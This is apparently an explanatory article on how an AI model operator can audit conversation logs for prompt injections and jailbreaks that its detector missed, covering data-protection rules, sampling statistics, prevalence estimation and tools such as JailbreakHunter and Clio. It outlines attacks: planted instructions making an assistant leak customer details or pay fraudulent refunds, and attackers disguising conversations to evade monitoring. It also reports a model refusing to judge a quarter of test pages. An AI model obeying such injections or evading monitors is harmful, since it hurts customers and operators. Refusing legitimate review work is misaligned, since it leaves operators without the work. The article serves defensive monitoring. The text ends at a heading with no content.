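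The operator must also name its purposes in advance and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. A privacy notice that mentions only improving answers is a weak basis for looking for attackers, so the operator should list security review as a separate purpose. The most likely legal basis for that review is the operator's legitimate interests. Under the GDPR's recitals, network and information security counts as such an interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, which favours reading a sample of conversations over reading all of them. Health details and other especially sensitive data need a further justification.

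The operator has to keep the logs secure and let staff use them only on its instructions. If it hires outside reviewers, it normally needs a contract that binds them to the same limits. Customers can ask for a copy of their own data. The operator may not keep identifiable data longer than its purposes require, though the GDPR sets no fixed storage period.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires logging for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that provides such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

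The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A furniture shop's assistant would normally fall outside both groups. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require anyone to search conversations for attacks. But a provider's 30-day log won't be enough for a company that will come under the Act.

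### Whether people should read conversations at all

Companies that are reducing human review still acknowledge its value. Anthropic writes that a person who reviews a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Microsoft warns customers that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate." Neither company gives a figure, and Anthropic's remark covers only flagged conversations. A second detector could recheck the unflagged ones, but a person would still have to look for attacks that both detectors missed.

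The main objection to random audits is that nearly everyone whose conversation is read has done nothing wrong. At the invented example's rate of missed attacks, reviewers would read thousands of innocent people's chats for each attack they found. Those people may have written about an illness or a divorce, and each additional reader could leak what they wrote. For some businesses, rules on legal privilege or drug-safety reports also restrict who may see their material.

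How much the privacy concern should count against human review depends on what the assistant can do. If it can pay refunds or send customer data, an undetected attack may harm customers' privacy more than a trained reviewer would. If it only gives opening hours, the operator can hardly justify letting strangers read the chats.

### Safeguards

Redacting personal details before anyone reads a log is an obvious first step, but in attack review it can also remove the evidence. In the bookcase conversation, a filter that masks email addresses would hide where the customer's details went. It is better to replace each address with a consistent label that shows whether it belongs to the customer, the shop or an outsider. The reviewer then sees that the assistant sent order details to an outside address, and can ask a colleague with greater access to reveal it. For chats used in training, Anthropic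 promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to remove the link to the user's ID before any review. An attack reviewer needs some link between conversations, which an account code provides.

The operator should also keep the team small and limit what each member can open. The 2024 rules in Microsoft's document are a detailed model. Reviewers retrieved individual conversations by request number, from secured workstations, after a manager had approved access. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers had to be located there. An audit team could follow the same procedure with randomly chosen request numbers instead of those of flagged conversations.

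Access records make misuse by reviewers easier to discover. Anthropic records every access to Covered Model conversations in a log that reviewers can't suppress or modify. Such a log is useful only if someone outside the team compares it with the cases assigned to each reviewer. If an employee looked up a neighbour's chats, the comparison would show an access that matched no assigned case.

Reviewers can read an automatic summary first and open the full text only if they need it. Anthropic's Clio, for example, summarises groups of conversations. Starting with summaries protects many users' privacy in a targeted search, but it can't replace full reading in a random audit, since a summary of the bookcase conversation might mention only a question about wall fixings. If a language model writes the summary from the full log, its input also includes the hidden instructions, and it may follow them.

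## Random audits: estimating how many attacks are missed

An operator with complete logs and people allowed to read them still has to choose which conversations they read. In the invented example, the 100 missed attacks are somewhere among the 999,100 unflagged conversations. The flagged conversations can't show how many attacks the detector missed, so the operator has to estimate that number from the unflagged ones.

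User complaints and a second detector are both unreliable ways to estimate how many attacks are missed. On the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to forbidden content (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A second detector makes errors of its own, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) say such errors bias any count that relies only on classifiers (*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*).

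In a random audit, attacks turn up at about the same rate as in all unflagged traffic, so the operator can scale the result up to estimate the total missed. A program could give each unflagged conversation a random number and send reviewers the thousand with the lowest numbers. Reviewing the first thousand conversations of a Monday morning instead would miss an attacker who works at night. The program should also draw single conversations rather than whole accounts. If one account were responsible for 60 of 100 missed attacks, a sample of accounts would contain either all 60 or none of them, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether that account was drawn.

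### The chance of finding anything

Let p be the share of unflagged conversations that are attacks, and n the number that reviewers read. One random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one attack is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example, p is 100 in 999,100, or about 0.0001. With n = 1,000, the chance that a sample contains no attacks is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the reviewers have a 9.5% chance of finding a missed attack. If they read a new sample of 1,000 every month, they have about an even chance of finding nothing for seven months.

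To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator needs to read n conversations, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 30,000 conversations, which is more than most small teams could read in a month.

### What a clean sample proves

In practice, the operator doesn't know p and has to work backward from the sample. Suppose the reviewers read n conversations and find no attacks. The operator can then calculate the value of p that would give this result only a 5% chance of occurring, by again solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, this time for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

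If a random sample of n conversations contains no attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of attacks is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true share were higher, at least 95% of random samples of that size would contain an attack.

For a clean sample of 1,000, the bound is 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 missed attacks among the 999,100 conversations. The detector's recall could then be as low as 400 in 3,400, or 12%. Larger samples give stronger guarantees, but they are also less likely to be clean:

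| Conversations read, no attack found | Chance of this result with 100 missed attacks | Upper bound on missed attacks | Lowest recall it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 3,000 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 300 | 57% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 100 | 80% |

Doctors have long had the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article, urges surgeons to learn the rule, which it takes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A surgeon who has done a new operation 30 times without a death can be confident only that the death rate is below about 10%.

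Security researchers use such bounds too. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a tool that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications. In one test the tool blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and the paper reports a 95% upper bound of 0.22% on the rate of false blocks. The rule of three would give 0.17%. The higher figure matches the Wilson interval, a common alternative formula that gives a slightly higher bound when the count is zero. Under either bound, the tool could still wrongly block well over a thousand requests a day if it handled a million legitimate ones.

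The upper bound is a poor estimate of the actual number, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound to be safe can lead to worse decisions when it feeds into further calculations. An operator that planned for 3,000 missed attacks a month might buy a much stricter detector and annoy thousands of customers to stop a hundred attacks. Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the new data with what the analyst already knew. Suppose earlier audits of the same assistant had covered 20,000 conversations and found two attacks, which suggests about 100 missed attacks a month. The new audit's 1,000 clean conversations lower the estimate only slightly, to two in 21,000, or about 95 a month.

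This works only while the earlier audits still describe the traffic. If somebody published a new jailbreak last week, they don't, and the operator can use only the new sample. The same caution applies to pooling. Twelve clean monthly samples of 1,000 make a clean sample of 12,000, which lowers the bound to an average of 250 missed attacks a month, for a recall of at least 62%. But an average over the year could hide a campaign that began in December.

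### When the sample contains attacks

An operator that reads 30,000 conversations will probably find some attacks. If it finds three, each represents about 33 missed attacks in the full traffic, so the operator would estimate 100 missed attacks and a recall of 80%. This happens to be exactly right, but the operator couldn't know that. With only three finds, the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 290 missed attacks, which corresponds to a recall between 95% and 58%.

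A more precise estimate requires reading far more conversations. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the share of missed items to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. For the invented operator, that would mean an estimate between 80 and 120 missed attacks, which would require a simple random sample of about 490,000 conversations, or half of the unflagged traffic. The sample must be this large because precision depends mainly on how many attacks it contains, and at this prevalence a random sample contains about one attack per 10,000 conversations.

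### Reading more where the risk is higher

If the operator stores detector scores, it can use them to divide the unflagged conversations into strata, for example a small group that scored just below the threshold and a large group that scored lower. In stratified sampling, the operator draws a random sample from each stratum, estimates the number of attacks in each, and adds up the estimates. It can read a much larger share of one stratum than of another, as long as it scales up each stratum's count according to the share it read.

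Suppose the riskiest 1% of the unflagged traffic contains 60 of the 100 missed attacks, and reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each stratum.

| | Riskiest 1% | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,991 | 989,109 |
| Missed attacks (unknown to the operator) | 60 | 40 |
| Conversations read | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations that each one stands for | 10 | 989 |
| Attacks found, on average | 6 | 0.04 |

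In a typical month, the reviewers find about six attacks in the risky stratum and none in the rest. The correct method gives each attack a sampling weight, which is the number of conversations it stands for. Each of the six attacks counts as 10, so the estimate for the risky stratum is 60 missed attacks. Applying the unweighted rate of six attacks in 2,000 conversations to all traffic would wrongly give an estimate of nearly 3,000.

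The weights make the estimate unbiased, so it would be right on average if the operator repeated the audit many times. In any one month, it can be far off. About 96% of the time, the sample from the rest contains no attack and the estimate is around 60. The other 4% of the time, the sample usually contains one attack, which counts as 989 and raises the estimate to about 1,050. These estimates average 100, though hardly any month's estimate is close to that.

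The operator should therefore report the bound as well as the estimate. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean conversations from the rest give an upper bound of about 2,970 missed attacks there. Adding the 60 from the risky stratum brings the total to about 3,030, no better than the 3,000 from a clean random sample of only 1,000 conversations. Reviewers could read all 9,991 risky conversations and find all 60 attacks, but only reading more of the rest can lower the bound there. If they had instead drawn 2,000 conversations from the whole traffic, they would most likely have found no attacks, but that result would have halved the bound to 1,500.

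The standard formula for minimising error in the estimated total would give the risky stratum only about 220 of the 2,000 readings, even though it holds 60% of the missed attacks. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the other conversations, where finding one attack more or fewer changes the estimate by hundreds. With this split, the operator could match the precision of a simple random sample with about half as much reading.

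Wei and colleagues found a similar saving in an experiment with real text. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. To show why, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million reader comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. They then simulated an audit of the comments that had passed the filter, using a language model's scores to divide them into strata. The best method of stratifying needed up to half as many human labels as simple random sampling.

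A poor scoring model makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people make the final judgement and each stratum gets its own random sample. An operator can therefore use scores from the detector it is checking, even if it doesn't trust them.

The formula for the best split requires the attack rate in each stratum, which is what the operator is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues suggest reading a small pilot sample from every stratum first and using the results to allocate the rest. That worked in their data, where 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic. Missed attacks in the invented example are about 400 times rarer, so pilot samples would nearly always contain none, and the operator would have to guess where attacks are likely.

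### Pinterest's daily measurement

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It estimates what share of views went to content that violated a given policy. Instead of dividing the content into strata, it gives each item its own chance of selection. The weight of an item is:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the number of views the item received that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small number ε lets even an item with a score of almost zero enter the sample. An item's chance p of selection in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

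The system then has to undo this deliberate distortion. It uses the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, a formula from 1943 that divides each drawn item by its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Y is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and both sums run over the sample. With Pinterest's usual settings, the views cancel out, and each item counts in inverse proportion to its risk score. An item with a score of 0.8 is eight times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular one with a score of 0.1, so it counts an eighth as much. Conversation logs have no view counts, so C would be 1.

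In three policy areas, weighting by risk put 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating items into the sample as weighting by views alone. Pinterest does not disclose its prevalence of violating content, so Dobi and colleagues tested the method's precision on 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violating. With samples of 10,000, raising γ, which controls the strength of the risk weighting, from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The few low-risk items in the sample had such large weights that the 10,000 labels gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

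The simulation shows that concentrating a sample on the most suspicious conversations can ruin the estimate. For an operator that wants to use the same sample to find attacks and estimate how many are missed, Dobi and colleagues recommend the mildest weighting that produces enough positive cases.

They also simulated a risk score going stale. As the score became worse at separating good items from bad, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%. This is perhaps the method's most useful property for attack audits, because an attacker who learns to look harmless to the detector will make the estimate less precise but won't bias it, as long as every conversation keeps a known chance of selection.

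### Correcting for wrong labels

So far, the reviewers have recognised every attack and never mistaken a harmless conversation for one. Real labels contain errors. If a labeller catches a share r of the attacks and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless conversations, the measured prevalence is:

measured = r × true + f × (1 − true)

When attacks are rare, a labeller's false alarms can outnumber the attacks it correctly identifies. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with r = 90% and f = 0.1% produces an estimate that is 90% too high. In the invented example, attacks are ten times rarer. The same labeller would mark about 90 of the 100 missed attacks and about 999 harmless conversations, so the operator would believe it had missed nearly eleven times as many attacks as it had.

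If the operator knows r and f, it can reverse the effect with the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true = (measured − f) / (r − f)

With the right values, this gives exactly 100 missed attacks, but the result is very sensitive to f. If the operator thought f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate 211 missed attacks, and at 0.11% it would get a negative number. To measure f to within 0.01 percentage points, the operator would have to check the labels on about 380,000 harmless conversations.

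A second reading takes much less work. In a random audit of 30,000 conversations, this labeller would flag about 30 harmless conversations and about three attacks, and a second reviewer could quickly check all 33. This removes most false alarms but doesn't recover attacks that the first reader missed. Such misses are common in this kind of work because labellers miss more positive cases when these are rare (Epping and Caplin, 2026, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*). To account for them, the operator has to divide its estimates and bounds by r, the share of attacks that reviewers catch when they read them. If r is 80%, the upper bound on missed attacks after a clean sample of 1,000 rises from 3,000 to about 3,750.

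Pinterest uses language models for most of its labels, which costs about 95% less than human review. Before a new measurement goes live, the labeller must agree closely enough with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, human validators check a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the measured rate suddenly rises, the system labels the same items again, and experts check the ones that affect the estimate most.

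The models were roughly as good as a single human reviewer, but they varied a lot. The share of violations caught by Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 percentage points lower than one trained reviewer's in one policy area, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 8 points higher in another. Three models voting came within two points of the single reviewer on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Three people voting did about three points better than one person, so one person's review is also an imperfect standard.

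Newer methods estimate the prevalence and the labeller's error rates together. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of outputs labelled by both people and a language model with a large set labelled only by the model. The method uses the small set to calculate a plausible range for each error rate, then looks for the combination of prevalence and error rates within those ranges that best explains all the labels. In the paper's tests, the basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a stratified version reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

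This wouldn't help much with a small audit for attacks. If people label 500 random conversations from the invented traffic, they will almost certainly find no attacks, and so learn nothing about how many the model catches. The method would then allow any value of r between about 12% and 88%. The operator could measure r on known attacks instead, but those may be easier to recognise than the ones its detector missed, especially if the labeller and the detector are similar models.

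### How large platforms publish prevalence

Social platforms have run similar audits for years and publish some of the results. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the share of content views that showed content that breaks its rules. Its staff label random samples of views, and for some kinds of violations they sample more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups rather than in the main feed. A second person may check a label, and a third decides if the two disagree. Facebook (2019) compared the method to air-quality stations, which test samples of air to estimate how much pollution people breathe. The estimate includes content that nobody detected or reported, just as an audit of unflagged conversations includes attacks that detection missed.

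According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), between 0.07% and 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 were of forbidden nudity or sexual activity, and between 0.20% and 0.21% were of violent and graphic content. The report also gives the precision of enforcement, about 91% on Facebook, which Meta calculates from a separate sample of its enforcement actions. For the rarest violations, Meta's samples often contain too few cases for an estimate, so it publishes only an upper limit, and it gives 0.04% for terrorist propaganda as an example. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7,500 views containing no terrorist propaganda would support that limit.

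YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate. Google's *Transparency Report* shows it falling from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explain that reviewers judge a sample of viewed videos, that the rate leaves out spam, and that the published intervals don't account for reviewers' mistakes.

Labeling mistakes can matter more than sampling error. Between two reporting periods, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent increase to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples, so users may have seen no more nudity than before. Rule changes have a similar effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the Violative View Rate when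 YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025. An operator that redefines what counts as an attack, or retrains its reviewers, should have them relabel part of an old sample before comparing new figures with old ones.

Both companies have had outsiders check their work. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an independent assessment by the accounting firm EY, which found the enforcement metrics for late 2021 fairly stated in all material respects. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett, who called YouTube's methodology "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). These reviews offer some reassurance about the methods, but the companies chose and paid the reviewers.

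Outsiders can also sample public posts. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), professional fact-checkers looked for misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries, using a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country. Widely seen posts were more likely to be sampled. A sample of 500 is enough for a problem that affects several percent of posts, but it may well contain no cases of a problem that affects fewer than 0.6%.

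### How attacks on AI systems differ

The violations that Meta and YouTube measure are rare, but missed attacks may be much rarer. Violent and graphic content accounts for about 20 in every 10,000 views on Facebook, compared with one missed attack in 10,000 conversations in the invented example. An assistant's real rate could be higher or lower, and no operator appears to have published one. If the real rate is close to the example, most audits will produce an upper limit like those Meta uses for its rarest categories. Outsiders can't estimate the rate themselves, as they can for public posts, because conversation logs are private. Meta also excludes private messages from its prevalence estimates.

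Views are also a poor measure of an attack's harm, though they are reasonable for a video, because an attacker can empty a refund account in a single conversation. An operator could adapt Pinterest's formula by replacing views with what the assistant was able to do in the conversation, such as the amount of money it could pay out. Reviewers would then read more of the conversations in which a missed attack would be expensive. However, the estimate would be a share of the money at risk instead of a share of conversations.

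People who post forbidden videos also try to evade moderation, but an attacker on an AI system can often test many wordings in private and immediately see which ones work. If he also learns which conversations the operator considers risky, he can make his own look ordinary. In the invented example, the 60 attacks in the riskiest 1% would then move into the other 99%, which would contain all 100 attacks. The attacker can't avoid random selection, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations from that group would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the attacks.

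Each estimate also applies only to the period the sample came from. The prevalence of nudity on a large platform changes slowly because it depends on the habits of millions of people, but a single attacker with a working method and a script can add 500 missed attacks in a weekend. The detector's recall would then fall from 80% to 40%, even though the detector had not changed.

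## Targeted search: finding attacks that chance would not reach

In the invented example, a team that reads 1,000 random unflagged conversations a month will find a missed attack about once every ten months. A targeted search can find attacks much sooner. Its results can't be used to estimate how common missed attacks are, but finding a single attack can expose a whole campaign.

### Where to start

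If the operator has stored the detector's scores, they are the easiest place to start. In the example, reviewers who read the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations will find one missed attack per 167 conversations, instead of one per 10,000. This only helps with attacks that the detector came close to flagging, and a fraudulent refund request may score as low as an honest one.

The operator can also look for conversations that resemble known attacks. A search for exact phrases is fast but fails if the attacker rewords the request. A better method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The known attacks can come from earlier finds or from outside. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company checks its own records against industry reports and open-source repositories,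 and watches social media and hacker forums. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, an operator can search old logs for it. The search will miss an unpublished method unless it resembles a known one.

Unusual account behaviour is another lead. Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. In the furniture shop, an account that sends 300 messages overnight, nearly all about discount codes, is worth reviewing. This check catches people who try many wordings or run a script, but not someone who succeeds at the first attempt. It also misses indirect injections, because the account belongs to an innocent customer who behaves normally. For those, reviewers should search for other conversations involving the same source. If a web page made the assistant email one customer's address to a stranger, they should read every other conversation in which the assistant opened that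 page.

Searching for odd outcomes is probably the best way to start looking for silent attacks, since outcomes don't depend on the attacker's wording. The shop can list every refund its assistant paid for furniture that never came back, or every email it sent to an address that appears nowhere in the customer's account. A simple database query is enough if the payment and warehouse records carry the conversation identifier. However, a missing sofa may not look suspicious until the return period ends, and by then a 30-day log no longer contains the conversation. The search also misses attacks that have no odd outcome, such as the hidden line about the second lamp.

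User reports are rare, but they can lead reviewers to attacks that every other search misses. Support staff should pass on complaints that don't mention the assistant, such as one about an email the customer doesn't remember sending. Reviewers can use the account and the date to find the conversation. User reports won't reveal attacks that harm only the operator.

Most leads from a targeted search turn out not to be attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search through about a year of web pages read by a deployed browser agent, an assistant that reads and operates websites for its users. A classifier and 25 keyword patterns picked out about 1.15 million pages. The researchers removed duplicates and had three language models vote twice on each remaining page. They required four of the six votes to count a page as an injection, and only 58,036 of these pages,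 or 5.3%, met that threshold.

### An early tool for analysts

A reviewer who reads suspicious conversations one at a time may not notice that several belong together. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early tool that helps human analysts see such groups. It maps conversations so that similar ones lie close together, and shows how closely each user message resembles 666 published jailbreak prompts.

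In one trial, a safety researcher filtered a public collection of a million chats down to 399 English conversations with GPT-4 that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged. The tool counted 25 of the 28 conversations in one area of the map as successful attacks. Many of them began similarly. In the one the researcher opened, the user had told the model to write a content warning and then set up a sexual story. The moderation system flagged the model's answers from the sixth turn on, although it did not flag the user's message in the sixth turn. The prompt matched none of the 666 prompts on file, though the researcher later found it in another paper.

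All nine experts who tried the tool found jailbreaks with it, but the trials didn't measure how many they missed. The tool is weakest on silent attacks because it counts an attack as successful only if the moderation system flagged one of the model's answers. Both published searches also began by filtering for such flags. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can miss subtle jailbreaks.

### How Clio groups conversations

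Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced in December 2024, doesn't need a flag to start from. It groups conversations by content in five steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. For the play about the shop clerk, the answer might be "write a scene in which a clerk reads out a discount code". A program records simple attributes, such as the number of messages, directly.
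2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding.
3. A program groups the embeddings by k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads samples from each group, writes a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
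5. People browse the groups, sort them by attributes such as the share of refusals, and investigate any that look suspicious.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats to the right topic, but those chats covered a planned range of topics and didn't test whether Clio can recognize disguised content.

To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that come from only a few accounts. For safety work, Anthropic switches this rule off and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts.

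### What Clio found

Clio was most clearly successful at finding campaigns whose conversations looked harmless individually. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to start sexual role-play. According to Tamkin and colleagues, several of these campaigns used formats that would have evaded simple text matching.

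Anthropic also used Clio to look for gaps in its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures tended to rise together (r = 0.71).

The clusters that didn't fit the pattern were more informative. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures don't give the classifiers' recall, because some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused others. The classifiers also wrongly flagged requests for help with a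 CV and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of their monsters' combat strength.

Anthropic's comparison assumed that the concern ratings were correct. But the company has since described its classifiers as prompted or specially trained Claude models, so the rater and the classifiers may have shared weaknesses. A kind of attack that looks harmless to Claude would get both low ratings and few flags, so the comparison would not reveal it.

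Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for rare cases such as a single example of extreme misuse. A campaign can also be too small for Clio to find. Suppose 60 of the 100 missed attacks in the invented example belong to one campaign, and the operator runs Clio on a random 100,000 conversations. That sample would include about six of the 60. Clio sorts a large sample into thousands of clusters, so the six would probably end up in a bigger group with a title like "creative writing about shops".

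The operator can improve its chances of finding attacks by first narrowing the traffic it searches. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it ran Clio only on conversations in which Claude was operating one. The furniture shop could likewise cluster only the conversations that ended in a refund.

### What followed Clio

Anthropic soon added a method that usually reviews one user at a time. A language model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries together (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, February 2025). A request to click a button on a website could be part of an ordinary software test, but hundreds of similar requests may point to a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

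The second summary cites particular interactions as evidence. If a reviewer agrees that it suggests misuse, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others, so she doesn't see only the ones the model picked. The model's instructions describe known harms but also require it to report anything else that is overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions didn't specifically cover. Staff who compared summaries with the original interactions judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. This comparison didn't measure how much misuse the method missed.

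Other work has concentrated on privacy, after *CLIOPATRA* (2026) showed that private information can leak from Clio's summaries. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Google's Calliope, which does not use embeddings. A language model reduces each conversation to a short summary and a few keywords, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and assigns each summary to a topic. An analyst can steer the grouping with written instructions, for example by asking for groups by method of persuasion instead of by subject.

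Calliope and its predecessor *Urania* (2025) can also guarantee differential privacy, meaning that adding or removing any one conversation hardly changes the result. This is a drawback when searching for attacks, because a single attack can't stand out. In its private mode, Calliope drops rare keywords and can't reveal which conversations belong to a topic. An operator looking for attackers would have to run it without the guarantee and restrict who sees the output.

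### Language models as first readers

An operator can also have a language model read every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose the model has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and reads 100,000 unflagged conversations from the invented example, about ten of which are attacks. The model picks out about nine of the attacks and about 100 harmless conversations. People then read about 109 conversations to confirm nine attacks. If they chose at random, they would have to read about 90,000 to find as many.

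People still have to confirm each result. An operator that blocked accounts based on the model's output alone would block about eleven innocent customers for every attacker.

Both rates in this calculation are assumptions. If recall is lower, people see fewer of the ten attacks, and raising the false-alarm rate to 1% would give them 1,000 harmless conversations to read. There doesn't seem to be a published test of a 2026 frontier model on the unflagged traffic of a live assistant, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

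### How many false alarms to expect

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on web pages, most of them based on injections from real websites. Each page came in two otherwise identical versions, one with an injection and one without, so recall equals twice the published accuracy, minus one, plus the published false-alarm rate. The table applies the results for pages in HTML, the code used to write web pages, to the 100,000 conversations.

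| First reader | Recall | False alarms | Attacks found, of 10 | Harmless conversations to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 10 | 1,350 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 8 | 4,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 10 | 14,300 |

The two frontier models have close to the assumed recall, but their false-alarm rates are 40 and 143 times the assumed rate. Over a full month of traffic, Opus 5.5 would send people about 40,000 harmless conversations to review. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector which the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection, did better than both, but its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it read the same pages in a simpler text format.

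Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. Counting these refusals as flags would raise the model's false-alarm rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%, while ignoring them would leave those pages unreviewed.

Web pages are full of buttons and instructions, so a shop's chats might produce fewer false alarms. But the recall figures are probably too high for silent attacks. The collection included only pages that a classifier or keyword pattern had flagged and in which language models had then detected the injection, so the test mostly lacked attacks that models can't detect.

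One result supports this kind of second reading. Some models followed injections while carrying out a user's task, but recognised the same injections when asked to look for them. An operator may therefore learn something by asking even the model that fell for an attack to review the log.

False-alarm rates can be much lower on other material. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) hid instructions to AI reviewers in commercial contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on the unaltered contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, wrongly flagged between 1.7% and 5% of them, compared with 67% of harmless HTML pages in the web page test. When Haiku read everything and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged, they caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

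That appears to confirm the assumption, but the test was too small to establish a rate of 0.1%. The percentages for Haiku correspond to one and three errors in 60 contracts, so the researchers probably tested the language models on only 60 contracts from each of their two collections. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 120 contracts is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5%. An operator would need to test about 3,000 harmless documents without a false alarm to support a rate of 0.1%.

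It should use its own logs for this. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 67% of the harmless tool outputs in a customer-service simulation.

If the reading load is still too high, the shop can restrict the model to conversations where an attack would do serious harm. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve a refund or an outgoing email. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, people would read about 200 harmless ones. This restriction would miss attacks that need no tool, such as a jailbreak for a discount code.

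### How many attacks a model catches

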